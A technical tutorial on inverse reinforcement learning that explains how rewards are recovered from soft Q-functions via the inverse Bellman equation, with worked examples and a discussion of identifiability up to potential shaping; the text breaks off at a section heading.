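# Recovering rewards from learned action-values with the inverse Bellman equation, using fixed demonstration data

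## Experts, values and fixed datasets

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by maximizing a reward, a number that scores each step it takes. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of how an expert (a skilled person or machine) behaved and infers a reward that would explain the behavior. This is useful partly because good rewards are hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg in a hole, working from camera pixels, takes a non-trivial reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning can also be used to study the expert, as when a health economist wants to know what trade-off between risk and benefit a physician's prescriptions imply.

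One family of inverse methods first fits a function that estimates the long-run value of each action, then computes the reward from it by subtraction. These methods can work from a fixed set of demonstrations, without a simulator or further data collection.

### The decision process and the data

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent in state $s$ picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as a process with over 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (moves at intersections), and used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers to infer what drivers dislike about a road. Rewards in this model are negative costs. The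 destination is an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and where no further cost accrues.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value (at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps off counts for about 37%). The Q-function, or action-value, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards. The occupancy measure records where a policy spends its time:

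$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies sum to one. Given the occupancy measure, a policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of $r(s,a)$ for any reward function.

In the inverse problem, the analyst has a list of triples $(s,a,s')$. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, models the state-action pairs as independent draws from the expert's occupancy measure, with one next state drawn for each pair. The data contain no rewards, and the only information about the transition probabilities comes from the recorded next states. Researchers call this the offline or batch setting. It is stricter than the setting most of the field started with. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that imitation and inverse methods commonly assume the learner can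 interact with the environment as often as it likes. That assumption fails in a hospital, which can't try a half-trained treatment policy on patients to see which states it leads to.

### An expert who randomizes

Behavior tells us nothing about rewards until we assume some link between the two. The obvious assumption, that the expert always takes the best action, breaks on contact with data. An optimal policy generically picks a single action in each state, so a driver who turns left on Monday and right on Tuesday at the same junction has probability zero under the model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this statistical degeneracy. The standard repair is an expert who takes better actions more often, but not always. A Boltzmann-rational expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

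$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

This rule, the softmax, follows from assuming that the agent maximizes reward plus entropy. The entropy of a choice made with probabilities $q_a$ is $-\sum_a q_a\log q_a$. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ actions are equally likely. Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy bonus lets the model treat an expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so no demonstration is impossible under the model.

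To derive the rule, let $V(s)$ be the best total the agent can expect from state $s$, entropy bonuses included, and let $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. This is a soft Q-function, because it counts future entropy along with future reward. In state $s$ the agent has to choose probabilities $q_a$, summing to one, that maximize

$$\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a q_a\log q_a.$$

Set the derivative with respect to each $q_a$ to zero, with a multiplier $\eta$ for the constraint, and you get $Q(s,a) - \log q_a - 1 - \eta = 0$. Hence $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, which is the softmax. Now put the solution back. Since $\log q_a = Q(s,a) - \log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')$, the quantity $Q(s,a)-\log q_a$ is the same for every action, and the maximum equals that common number:

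$$V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

This is the soft value of the state. Substituting it into the definition of $Q$ gives the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Kang proves that this equation has exactly one bounded solution for any bounded reward, and that repeatedly plugging a guess into the right-hand side converges to that solution, with the worst-case error shrinking by at least a factor of $\gamma$ each time.

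Suppose a state has two actions with values 2 and 1. The expert takes the better one 73% of the time. The soft value is about 2.31, of which 1.73 is the average value of the chosen action and 0.58 is entropy. In general, the soft value lies between the largest action-value and that value plus $\log n$, so it is often called a smooth maximum. Taking logs of the softmax also gives $\log\pi(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so the expert's choice probabilities determine the differences between action-values in a state, but not their absolute level.

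The literature uses "Boltzmann-rational" in two senses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reserve it for a softmax over the ordinary optimal Q-function, which counts only rewards and takes a hard maximum at the next state; they call the soft version a maximal causal entropy policy. Kalweit, Werling and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, also build on the ordinary Q-function. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. An expert with the ordinary Q-function sees two equally good options at the first junction, so the separate route gets half the traffic and the other two get a quarter each. With soft values (and no discounting), the value of the shared stretch includes an extra $\log 2$ for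 the choice still to come, and each route gets a third. On held-out taxi trips, the soft, route-level model overlapped with the driver's actual path for 78.8% of the distance, a small gain over 77.3% for the ordinary, junction-level model. Below, "Boltzmann-rational" means the soft version unless the ordinary one is named.

Neither version is a serious theory of human psychology. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behavior can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. So a model that predicts the taxi driver's turns well can still be wrong about what the driver wants.

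Economists derive the same equations from a different model, called dynamic discrete choice. In this model, the person always takes the best action after adding to each action's value a private taste shock that the observer can't see. The shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that arises as the limit of maxima). Averaging over them gives exactly the softmax and the soft Bellman equation. Kang proves that, with matching scales, the two models imply the same distribution of triples $(s,a,s')$, so an observer can't tell from behavior alone whether a person has hidden tastes or likes to randomize.

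### Temperature and the units of reward

The derivation used an entropy weight of one. With a general weight $\sigma$, called the temperature, the policy is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$ and the soft value is $\sigma\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the expert becomes a strict optimizer, and as $\sigma$ grows without limit, the expert's choices become uniform regardless of the reward.

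Demonstrations can't reveal $\sigma$. Multiply the reward and the temperature by the same constant and $Q$ scales with them, the ratio $Q/\sigma$ stays put, and so does every choice probability. An expert who cares a lot and is careless looks identical to one who cares a little and is careful. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, follow the standard practice of setting the temperature to one and reading rewards in the resulting units. (They also take $\gamma$ as known, since recovering it from choices needs further assumptions.)

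In these units, an advantage of 1 in action-value multiplies the odds of choosing an action by $e$, about 2.7. If an expert takes one of two actions 99.9% of the time, their action-values differ by 6.9. The size of a recovered reward therefore partly reflects how consistent the expert was, so comparing raw magnitudes across two experts is risky. Converting rewards to familiar units requires information beyond the expert's choices. For example, Ziebart and colleagues expressed their road costs in seconds by fixing the speed of interstate driving at 65 miles per hour.

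### Copying the expert, or guessing the reward

The simplest way to use a file of demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which skips the reward. It trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. For a finite set of actions this is ordinary classification, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats it as an off-the-shelf step. Behavioral cloning is stable and works offline without modification.

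Behavioral cloning ignores how one step leads to the next. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes the familiar failure in which a small error takes the imitator to a state the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, and the errors compound. Behavioral cloning also produces only action probabilities, without identifying the goal behind the expert's actions. If a bridge closes, a copy of drivers' old habits is of little use, whereas a good estimate of how much they mind hills and traffic would let a planner compute new routes. Rawat and Rust cite a large example of estimating such preferences, in which Google Maps researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

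The older way to get such a reward is a loop. In the version of Ziebart and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the road (its type, speed and number of lanes, plus the kind of turn), and the unknowns are the weights. The loop goes like this:

1. Guess the weights.
2. Solve for the policy. A backward pass from the end of the trip computes, for every state, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all the paths that lead on from it, and ratios of these sums give the action probabilities.
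3. Run that policy forward from the starting state to find how often it would visit each state.
4. Compare the feature totals of these simulated trips with the drivers' totals, and shift the weights by a multiple of the difference. If real drivers cover more interstate miles than the model does, the weight on interstates goes up.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the totals match.

The correction in step 4 is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so the weights at the stopping point also maximize that likelihood. With deterministic roads, step 2 is the soft Bellman equation without discounting, written in exponentials. With random transitions, the two aren't quite the same. Gleave and Toyer show that the original formulation then favors risky actions, because it counts randomness in the outcomes as entropy, as well as randomness in the choices. Maximum *causal* entropy,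 a later formulation from Ziebart and coauthors, removes this bias by counting only the randomness in the choices.

With general rewards in place of weighted features, and leaving out a penalty on the reward, Garg and colleagues write the problem in a form equivalent to

$$\max_r\Big\{\mathbb{E}_E[r] - \max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_E[r]$ is the reward averaged over the expert's occupancy measure, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the same average for a competing policy, and $H(\pi)$ is that policy's discounted entropy. The outer search is for a reward that favors the expert over all other policies, and the inner search is for the strongest competing policy under that reward.

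The inner search is an entire reinforcement learning problem, which must be solved again each time the outer search adjusts the reward. One method is to iterate the Bellman equation. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the guaranteed rate of convergence implies about 460 sweeps over all states to cut the error a hundredfold. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in each sweep scales with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, unless the transitions have some special structure. Policy iteration, the main alternative, needs only a few rounds, but each requires solving a linear system. The number of operations for this grows with the cube of the number of states, reaching on the order of a trillion for 10,000 states.

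People have found versions that need less computation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, distinguish the nested loop, which solves for the policy fully between reward updates, from a single loop, which improves it by only one or a few steps. The single loop saves a lot of computation, but the reward and the policy still depend on each other while both are changing. Chen and colleagues attribute both unstable training and the remaining computation to this dependence. Their own method removes the loop and trains two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives in most of their tests. Kalweit and colleagues, who solve the decision process only once, report speedups of up to several orders of magnitude on the Objectworld benchmark. The two figures aren't comparable, since Kalweit and colleagues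 compared their method with maximum-entropy methods that use the full inner loop.

Offline, missing data is a bigger problem than speed. Step 3 requires knowing which states the *learner's* policy would visit, but the dataset records only where the expert went. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) argues that methods that sample from the current policy during training violate the premise that no more data can be collected, and that repeated policy optimization takes a lot of computation and is unstable in high-dimensional offline problems. One could estimate the transition probabilities from the triples and run the loop inside the estimated model. But that model's predictions are guesses wherever the expert never went, and optimizing for high reward can easily lead the policy there.

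Working with the Q-function directly removes the inner search. Garg and colleagues observe that once $Q$ is fixed, the best policy is its softmax. $Q$ also determines a reward, which can be found by solving the soft Bellman equation for $r$.

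## The inverse Bellman equation and the reward it defines

Move the next-state term of the soft Bellman equation to the other side and you get

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a).$$

This is the inverse Bellman equation, and the reward on the left is the implicit reward of $Q$. Computing a reward from its Q-function takes much less computation than the reverse. It requires only one subtraction per state-action pair, provided the average over next states is available, whereas computing a Q-function from a reward requires solving for a fixed point.

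### A two-state example

Let $\gamma = 0.5$. In state 1, Left ends the episode and Right leads to state 2. In state 2, both actions end the episode. The only non-zero reward is $\ln 3$ (about 1.10), for going Right in state 2. The end of the episode is an absorbing state with a single action and no reward, so its soft value is zero. (Giving it two actions would be a mistake. The entropy bonus would then accrue forever, and the end would be worth $\ln 2/(1-\gamma) = \ln 4$.)

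We compute the values backwards, starting from state 2. Nothing follows state 2, so its Q-values equal its rewards, 0 and $\ln 3$, and its soft value is $V(2)=\ln(1+3)=\ln 4$. Going Right in state 1 gives no immediate reward but leads to state 2, so $Q(1,\text{Right})=0.5\ln 4=\ln 2$. Since $Q(1,\text{Left})=0$, $V(1)=\ln(1+2)=\ln 3$. By the softmax, the expert goes Right with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 3/4 in state 2.

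The inverse Bellman equation recovers the four original rewards from the Q-values alone. For Right in state 1, it gives $\ln 2 - 0.5\ln 4 = 0$. For Right in state 2, it gives $\ln 3 - 0 = \ln 3$, and for both Left actions it gives zero.

### Why the inversion is exact

Garg and colleagues define the inverse operator in two versions. One takes a fixed policy $\pi$, which we can assume gives every action some probability:

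$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the average value of the policy's action plus the entropy of its choice. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, and write $Q$, $r$ and $\log\pi$ as vectors with one entry per state-action pair. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one pair $(s,a)$ to the next pair $(s',a')$. Then $r = Q - \gamma P^\pi(Q-\log\pi)$, and subtracting $\log\pi$ from both sides gives

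$$r - \log\pi = (I-\gamma P^\pi)(Q-\log\pi).$$

Everything now depends on whether $I-\gamma P^\pi$ has an inverse. Each row of $P^\pi$ is a probability distribution, so multiplying a vector by $P^\pi$ replaces its entries with averages of its entries and can't make the largest one bigger. Multiplying by $\gamma P^\pi$ therefore shrinks vectors by at least a factor of $\gamma$. It follows that the series $I+\gamma P^\pi+(\gamma P^\pi)^2+\dots$ converges, and its limit is the inverse. Hence

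$$Q = \log\pi + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\gamma P^\pi)^t\,(r-\log\pi),$$

so every reward has exactly one Q-function under $\pi$, and every Q-function exactly one reward. The sum is the discounted total of rewards and of $-\log\pi$, whose average is the entropy. The extra $\log\pi$ in front cancels the bonus for the current action, because a soft Q-function counts only future entropy.

The argument doesn't require a finite state space. Van der Laan and colleagues use the same invertibility, without the entropy terms, for bounded functions on general state spaces. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) also drops the entropy terms and substitutes $(I-\gamma P^\pi)Q$ for the reward in a loss on preference data, so it needs no separate reward model.

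With a Boltzmann-rational expert the policy isn't fixed. It is the softmax of $Q$, so it changes whenever $Q$ does, and the operator becomes

$$(\mathcal{T}^* Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')\Big].$$

This operator isn't linear, so there is no matrix to invert, and Kang instead uses a contraction to prove that each bounded reward $r$ has exactly one $Q$ with $\mathcal{T}^*Q=r$. A function $Q$ satisfies this equation exactly when it solves the soft Bellman equation for $r$, meaning that plugging $Q$ into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation returns $Q$. Suppose two candidates $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $\Delta$ anywhere. Then $\exp Q_1 \le e^{\Delta}\exp Q_2$ for each action. Summing over actions and taking logs shows that the soft value under $Q_1$ exceeds the one under $Q_2$ by at most $\Delta$, and the same holds with the candidates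 swapped. Averaging over next states can't widen the gap, and the discount multiplies it by $\gamma$. Each pass through the equation therefore reduces the largest gap between any two candidates to at most $\gamma$ times what it was, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem (a contraction of a complete space has exactly one fixed point), the equation has exactly one solution.

The two operators agree when $\pi$ is the softmax of $Q$, since $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ then equals $V(s)$ for every action. For any other policy, $V^\pi(s)$ is lower than $V(s)$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from the softmax, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Using the wrong policy therefore makes the implicit reward too high. This matters for continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, where Garg and colleagues can't compute the soft value exactly and train a separate policy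 to approximate the softmax. If that policy stayed at 50/50 in state 2 of the example, the estimated value of state 2 would be 1.24 instead of 1.39, and Right in state 1 would appear to earn 0.07.

### Reward, value and advantage

The softmax gives $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)$. Put this into the inverse Bellman equation:

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

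This form is useful offline because it separates $\log\pi$, which supervised learning can estimate through behavioral cloning, from the value terms, which must be estimated another way.

The term $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ is the soft version of the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the value of its state. With finitely many actions it is never positive. For the two-state example:

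| State and action | Q-value | Advantage, $\log\pi$ | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Left | 0 | −1.10 | 0 |
| 1, Right | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 2, Left | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 2, Right | 1.10 | −0.29 | 1.10 |

These columns are easy to confuse. Right in state 1 has a Q-value of 0.69 but a reward of zero, since all of its value comes from the chance to go Right again in state 2. Reading the Q-value as a reward would wrongly suggest that the expert likes the first move for its own sake. Advantages can't be read as rewards either, because they compare actions only within a state. Left earns nothing in either state, but its advantage is lower in state 2 because choosing it there gives up more.

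### Random outcomes and changed environments

The inverse Bellman equation averages over next states using the transition probabilities, so the same Q-function has different implicit rewards in different environments. If an analyst uses the Q-values in the table but wrongly believes that Right in state 1 reaches state 2 only half the time and otherwise ends the episode, the computed reward for Right is $\ln 2 - 0.5\times 0.5\ln 4$, or about 0.35. The expert then appears to value Right for itself, when it is only a way to reach another state. The Q-values are exact, so the error comes entirely from the assumed transitions. With a fixed dataset, the recorded next states are the only evidence about the true transition probabilities.

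Now suppose that the environment does change in this way, but the rewards stay the same. The value of Right in state 1 falls to 0.35, and a Boltzmann-rational expert would choose it 59% of the time instead of 67%. A planner with the true reward can compute the new probability, but the old Q-function, used directly as a policy, still gives 67%. Transferring the expert's preferences to a new environment therefore requires computing the reward with the *old* transition probabilities, then solving the soft Bellman equation again with the new ones. Garg and colleagues list the dependence on the dynamics as a limitation of their method, and suggest training an explicit reward model from the finished Q-function.

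They also compute a reward for each single transition,

$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s').$$

If every action has only one possible outcome, this equals the implicit reward. With random outcomes, only its average over next states equals the implicit reward. In the changed environment, going Right in state 1 scores $0.35-0.69=-0.35$ when it reaches state 2 and $+0.35$ when the episode ends. The average is zero, which matches the implicit reward. But reaching state 2 is the better outcome, and it gets the lower score because the formula subtracts a larger next-state value. So a single transition's score doesn't reliably show how good that transition was.

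In some environments, the reward depends on the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Q-function, soft or ordinary, determines such a reward only up to redistribution among the next states of each state-action pair. For example, an action that gives a reward of $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has the same Q-value as one that always gives zero, if both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. This is harmless for most purposes, since only the expected reward matters to an agent of this kind. Skalse and Abate show that advantages also lose potential shaping, meaning additions to the reward that cancel along a trajectory, so they carry less information than Q-functions.

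### Where the equation came from

Economists had the main idea in the early 1990s. At the time, estimating a dynamic choice model required the same sort of nested loop as early inverse reinforcement learning. *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (Hotz and Miller, 1993) showed how to avoid that loop by proving that the map from differences in action-values to choice probabilities is invertible for a wide class of taste shocks. With Gumbel shocks, the difference between two action-values is the log of the ratio of their choice probabilities. The value functions can therefore be written in terms of the transition probabilities, the payoffs and estimates of how often people choose each option.

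They applied the method to contraceptive choice among married couples in a 1975 American survey. One option, sterilization, was irreversible, so its value didn't depend on any later contraceptive choice and had a simple formula. They could then use the log-ratios to measure the values of the other options relative to it. Hotz, Miller and colleagues, in *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, later used simulation to handle models with no such option. Both papers estimate the parameters of a utility function rather than a separate reward for every state and action, but the step from choice frequencies to values is the same.

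Control engineers came to the idea from another side. They had long designed a function that guarantees stability, treated it as an optimal value function, and then solved for the cost that would make it optimal. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, brought data into this procedure. In their setting the controller chooses the distribution of the next state directly, and pays a price for departing from the system's passive drift, $p(x'\mid x)$. They fit the value function $v$ (an expected future cost, so lower is better) by maximum likelihood, which is a convex problem, and then compute the cost of each state. When the task ends at a terminal state, the formula is

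$$q(x) = v(x)+\log\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\exp(-v(x')).$$

They described it as the first inverse method that never solves the forward problem. On grid worlds, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning took about 20 times longer to reach the same answer. Although the data came from an ordinary decision process, which their model only approximates, the recovered policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on the smallest grid and 0.3% above it on the largest. In their framework the policy determines the cost uniquely, which isn't true of decision processes in general. This uniqueness depends on strong assumptions: the cost of a state doesn't depend on the action, the penalty for control has a fixed form, and the analyst knows the passive drift.

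The name "inverse Bellman equation" appears in a third line of work, which began with classifiers. A classifier that imitates an expert scores each action and picks the highest-scoring one, much as an optimal agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. Building on this resemblance, *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* applied a "reversed" Bellman equation to the scores to get a reward. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, used the equation while training the classifier, penalizing the rewards that its scores imply. The same three researchers then proved, in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that an explicit one-to-one operator links the solutions of the two problems.

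Piot and colleagues assumed an expert who always acts optimally, so their equation subtracts $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')]$ in place of the soft value. The contraction proof also works for the hard maximum. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of rewards for language models, uses this version to construct rewards by perturbing a Q-function and taking the reward that makes the perturbed function optimal. Applying the hard maximum to soft Q-values gives the wrong reward. In the two-state example, it gives Right in state 1 a reward of 0.14 instead of zero. Garg and colleagues credit Dvijotham and Todorov, as well as the 2017 paper, with similar operators. Their own method puts the soft operator into the maximum-entropy objective.

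### The right Q-function

By the one-to-one result, every bounded function of states and actions, even a neural network with random weights, is the exact soft Q-function of some reward. The existence of an implicit reward is therefore no evidence that it is the expert's reward. The Q-function must also be the expert's.

A close approximation of $Q$ may not be enough either. If a fitted $Q$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the contraction argument limits the error in the reward to $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, which can still be large relative to the reward. At $\gamma=0.99$, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a value of about 100, so a 1% error in $Q$ is as large as the reward itself. The error in the reward also depends on the pattern of the errors in $Q$. Adding a constant $c$ to $Q$ everywhere in a process that never ends shifts the reward by only $(1-\gamma)c$, while errors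 of opposite sign in a state and its successor add up.

Demonstrations give only the differences between Q-values within a state. In the two-state example these are $\ln 2$ in state 1 and $\ln 3$ in state 2, and even unlimited demonstrations would not determine the level of each pair. Suppose an analyst uses the log-probabilities of a perfect behavioral clone as the Q-function. Their softmax is the expert's policy, so they fit the data perfectly. Their exponentials sum to one in each state, so the soft value is zero in both states and the implicit reward is $\log\pi$, the advantage column of the table. This reward has four penalties, including one of 0.41 for a move that is free under the true reward, which has a single prize in state 2. A Boltzmann-rational expert would behave identically under either reward.

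## What the demonstrations leave undetermined

In the two-state example, infinitely many rewards explain the expert equally well, including the true reward and the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. Any two of them differ only by potential shaping.

### Potential shaping

Pick any bounded function $\Phi(s)$ of the state (a potential) and add it to the value of every action in that state, so that $\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. The softmax policy stays the same, because the same factor appears above and below the line:

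$$\frac{e^{\Phi(s)}\exp Q(s,a)}{e^{\Phi(s)}\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

The factor also comes out of the logarithm in the soft value, so $\tilde V(s)=V(s)+\Phi(s)$. Put both into the inverse Bellman equation and the implicit reward becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')+\Phi(s')\big]=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')].$$

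Each reward has exactly one soft Q-function, so $\tilde Q$ is the soft Q-function of $\tilde r$. A Boltzmann-rational expert therefore behaves the same under $\tilde r$ as under $r$.

The expert doesn't respond to the extra term because its discounted sum along a trajectory depends only on the starting state, which the expert can't change. The first step contributes $\Phi(s_0)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second, after discounting, contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. The $\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel, as do all the later ones, leaving only $\Phi(s_0)$. With random transitions, the same cancellation happens on average. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and coauthors showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of ordinary decision processes, which have no entropy term.

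A constant potential $c$ adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward, including the absorbing state's, so behavior never reveals the overall level of the reward. A bonus added only to the steps before the end would give the expert an incentive to delay the end. In the two-state example, the reward at the end is known to be zero, which forces $\Phi$ to be zero there but leaves $\Phi(1)$ and $\Phi(2)$ free.

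### No other freedom, and no cure in more data

The converse also holds: two rewards that produce the same policy can differ *only* by shaping. Suppose $r_1$ and $r_2$ both lead to the policy $\pi$, with soft values $V_1$ and $V_2$. Each then satisfies $r_i(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V_i(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_i(s')]$. Subtract one from the other and $\log\pi$ drops out:

$$r_1(s,a)-r_2(s,a)=\big(V_1(s)-V_2(s)\big)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_1(s')-V_2(s')\big].$$

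The difference between the two rewards is a shaping term with $\Phi=V_1-V_2$. The subtraction works only if both rewards are paired with the same transitions, discount factor and temperature, so the analyst has to fix these beforehand.

In Cao and colleagues' formulation, every function $v(s)$ is the soft value of exactly one reward that produces a given policy. The data are therefore consistent with any value function. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state. In deep inverse Q-learning, this shortfall appears as a rank-deficient system of equations. The two-state example has four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities.

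Economists had made this point two decades earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) used a two-period model that allowed any known distribution of taste shocks, including the Gumbel. They proved that the data determine the utilities uniquely once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the shock distribution, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference option. Changing any of these changes which utilities fit the data. They also found that assuming an absorbing state, as many applied papers do, adds no identifying power.

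More data would not resolve the ambiguity in the reward. Cao and colleagues assume demonstrations so long that every action occurs infinitely often in every state. Such demonstrations reveal the policy and the transition probabilities exactly, but the reward remains ambiguous because different rewards can lead to the same policy and hence to the same distribution of data.

The choices alone don't determine the discount factor either. The reward $\log\pi$ has a soft value of zero in every state, so the discount factor only multiplies zero, and the reward explains the expert equally well at any $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0$, it describes an expert who ignores the future and whose immediate rewards alone account for the choices.

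Shaping leaves some quantities unchanged. If two actions in a state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the shaping term is the same for both, so the data determine the difference between their rewards. In state 2 of the example, both actions end the episode, and the reward for Right is $\ln 3$ higher than the reward for Left in every reward function consistent with the data. In state 1, the actions lead to different places, and the difference between their rewards can be any number. Shaping also shifts every policy's expected return from a given starting state by the same $\Phi(s)$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that any reward in the family therefore gives the correct difference in value between two policies, so $\log\pi$ is enough for comparing them.

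### Anchoring one action

Reporting a single reward means choosing one from the family of rewards consistent with the demonstrations. A penalty on squared rewards makes this choice implicitly, while a normalization makes it explicitly. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares representative.

The classic normalization in economics uses an anchor action $a_s$ in each state, whose reward $g(s)$ the analyst knows in advance. Doing nothing might have a reward of zero, for example. Write the reward of the anchor action in terms of the policy and the soft value, set it equal to $g(s)$, and rearrange:

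$$V(s)=g(s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a_s)}\big[V(s')\big].$$

Every term except $V$ is known or can be estimated from demonstrations. The equation is linear in $V$, unlike the soft Bellman equation, which contains a log-sum-exp. It has the form of an ordinary value equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives a reward of $g(s)-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ at each step. A state where the expert rarely takes the anchor action gets a high value, because other actions are evidently much better there.

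Kang shows that the contraction argument for the soft Bellman equation also works here, and is simpler, because $g(s)$ and $\log\pi$ are the same for any two candidates for $V$. These terms cancel, leaving only a discounted average of the gap between the candidates. So there is exactly one bounded solution, provided the anchor action's probability doesn't get arbitrarily close to zero. $V$ then determines $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and the inverse Bellman equation gives the reward.

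In the two-state example, suppose Left is the anchor, with its reward set to zero. Left always ends the episode, so the expected next-state value is zero, and $V(2)=-\ln\tfrac14=\ln4$ and $V(1)=-\ln\tfrac13=\ln3$, which are the true soft values. The reward for Right is then $\ln\tfrac34+\ln4=\ln3$ in state 2 and $\ln\tfrac23+\ln3-0.5\ln4=0$ in state 1. These rewards are correct because Left's true reward is zero in both states.

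Anchoring Right at zero gives worse results. That assumption is true in state 1 and false in state 2, but the recovered rewards are wrong in both states. Left gets $-1.10$ in state 2 and $-0.55$ in state 1. An error in one state's anchor spreads to every state that leads to it.

So the anchor needs outside justification, which can be hard to find. In Kang's example, a bus company replaces worn engines, and replacement is the anchor because the price of a new engine is known. But Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) point out in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* that the true cost of replacement may also depend on the old engine's resale value, which could vary with its mileage.

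### Fixing the average reward

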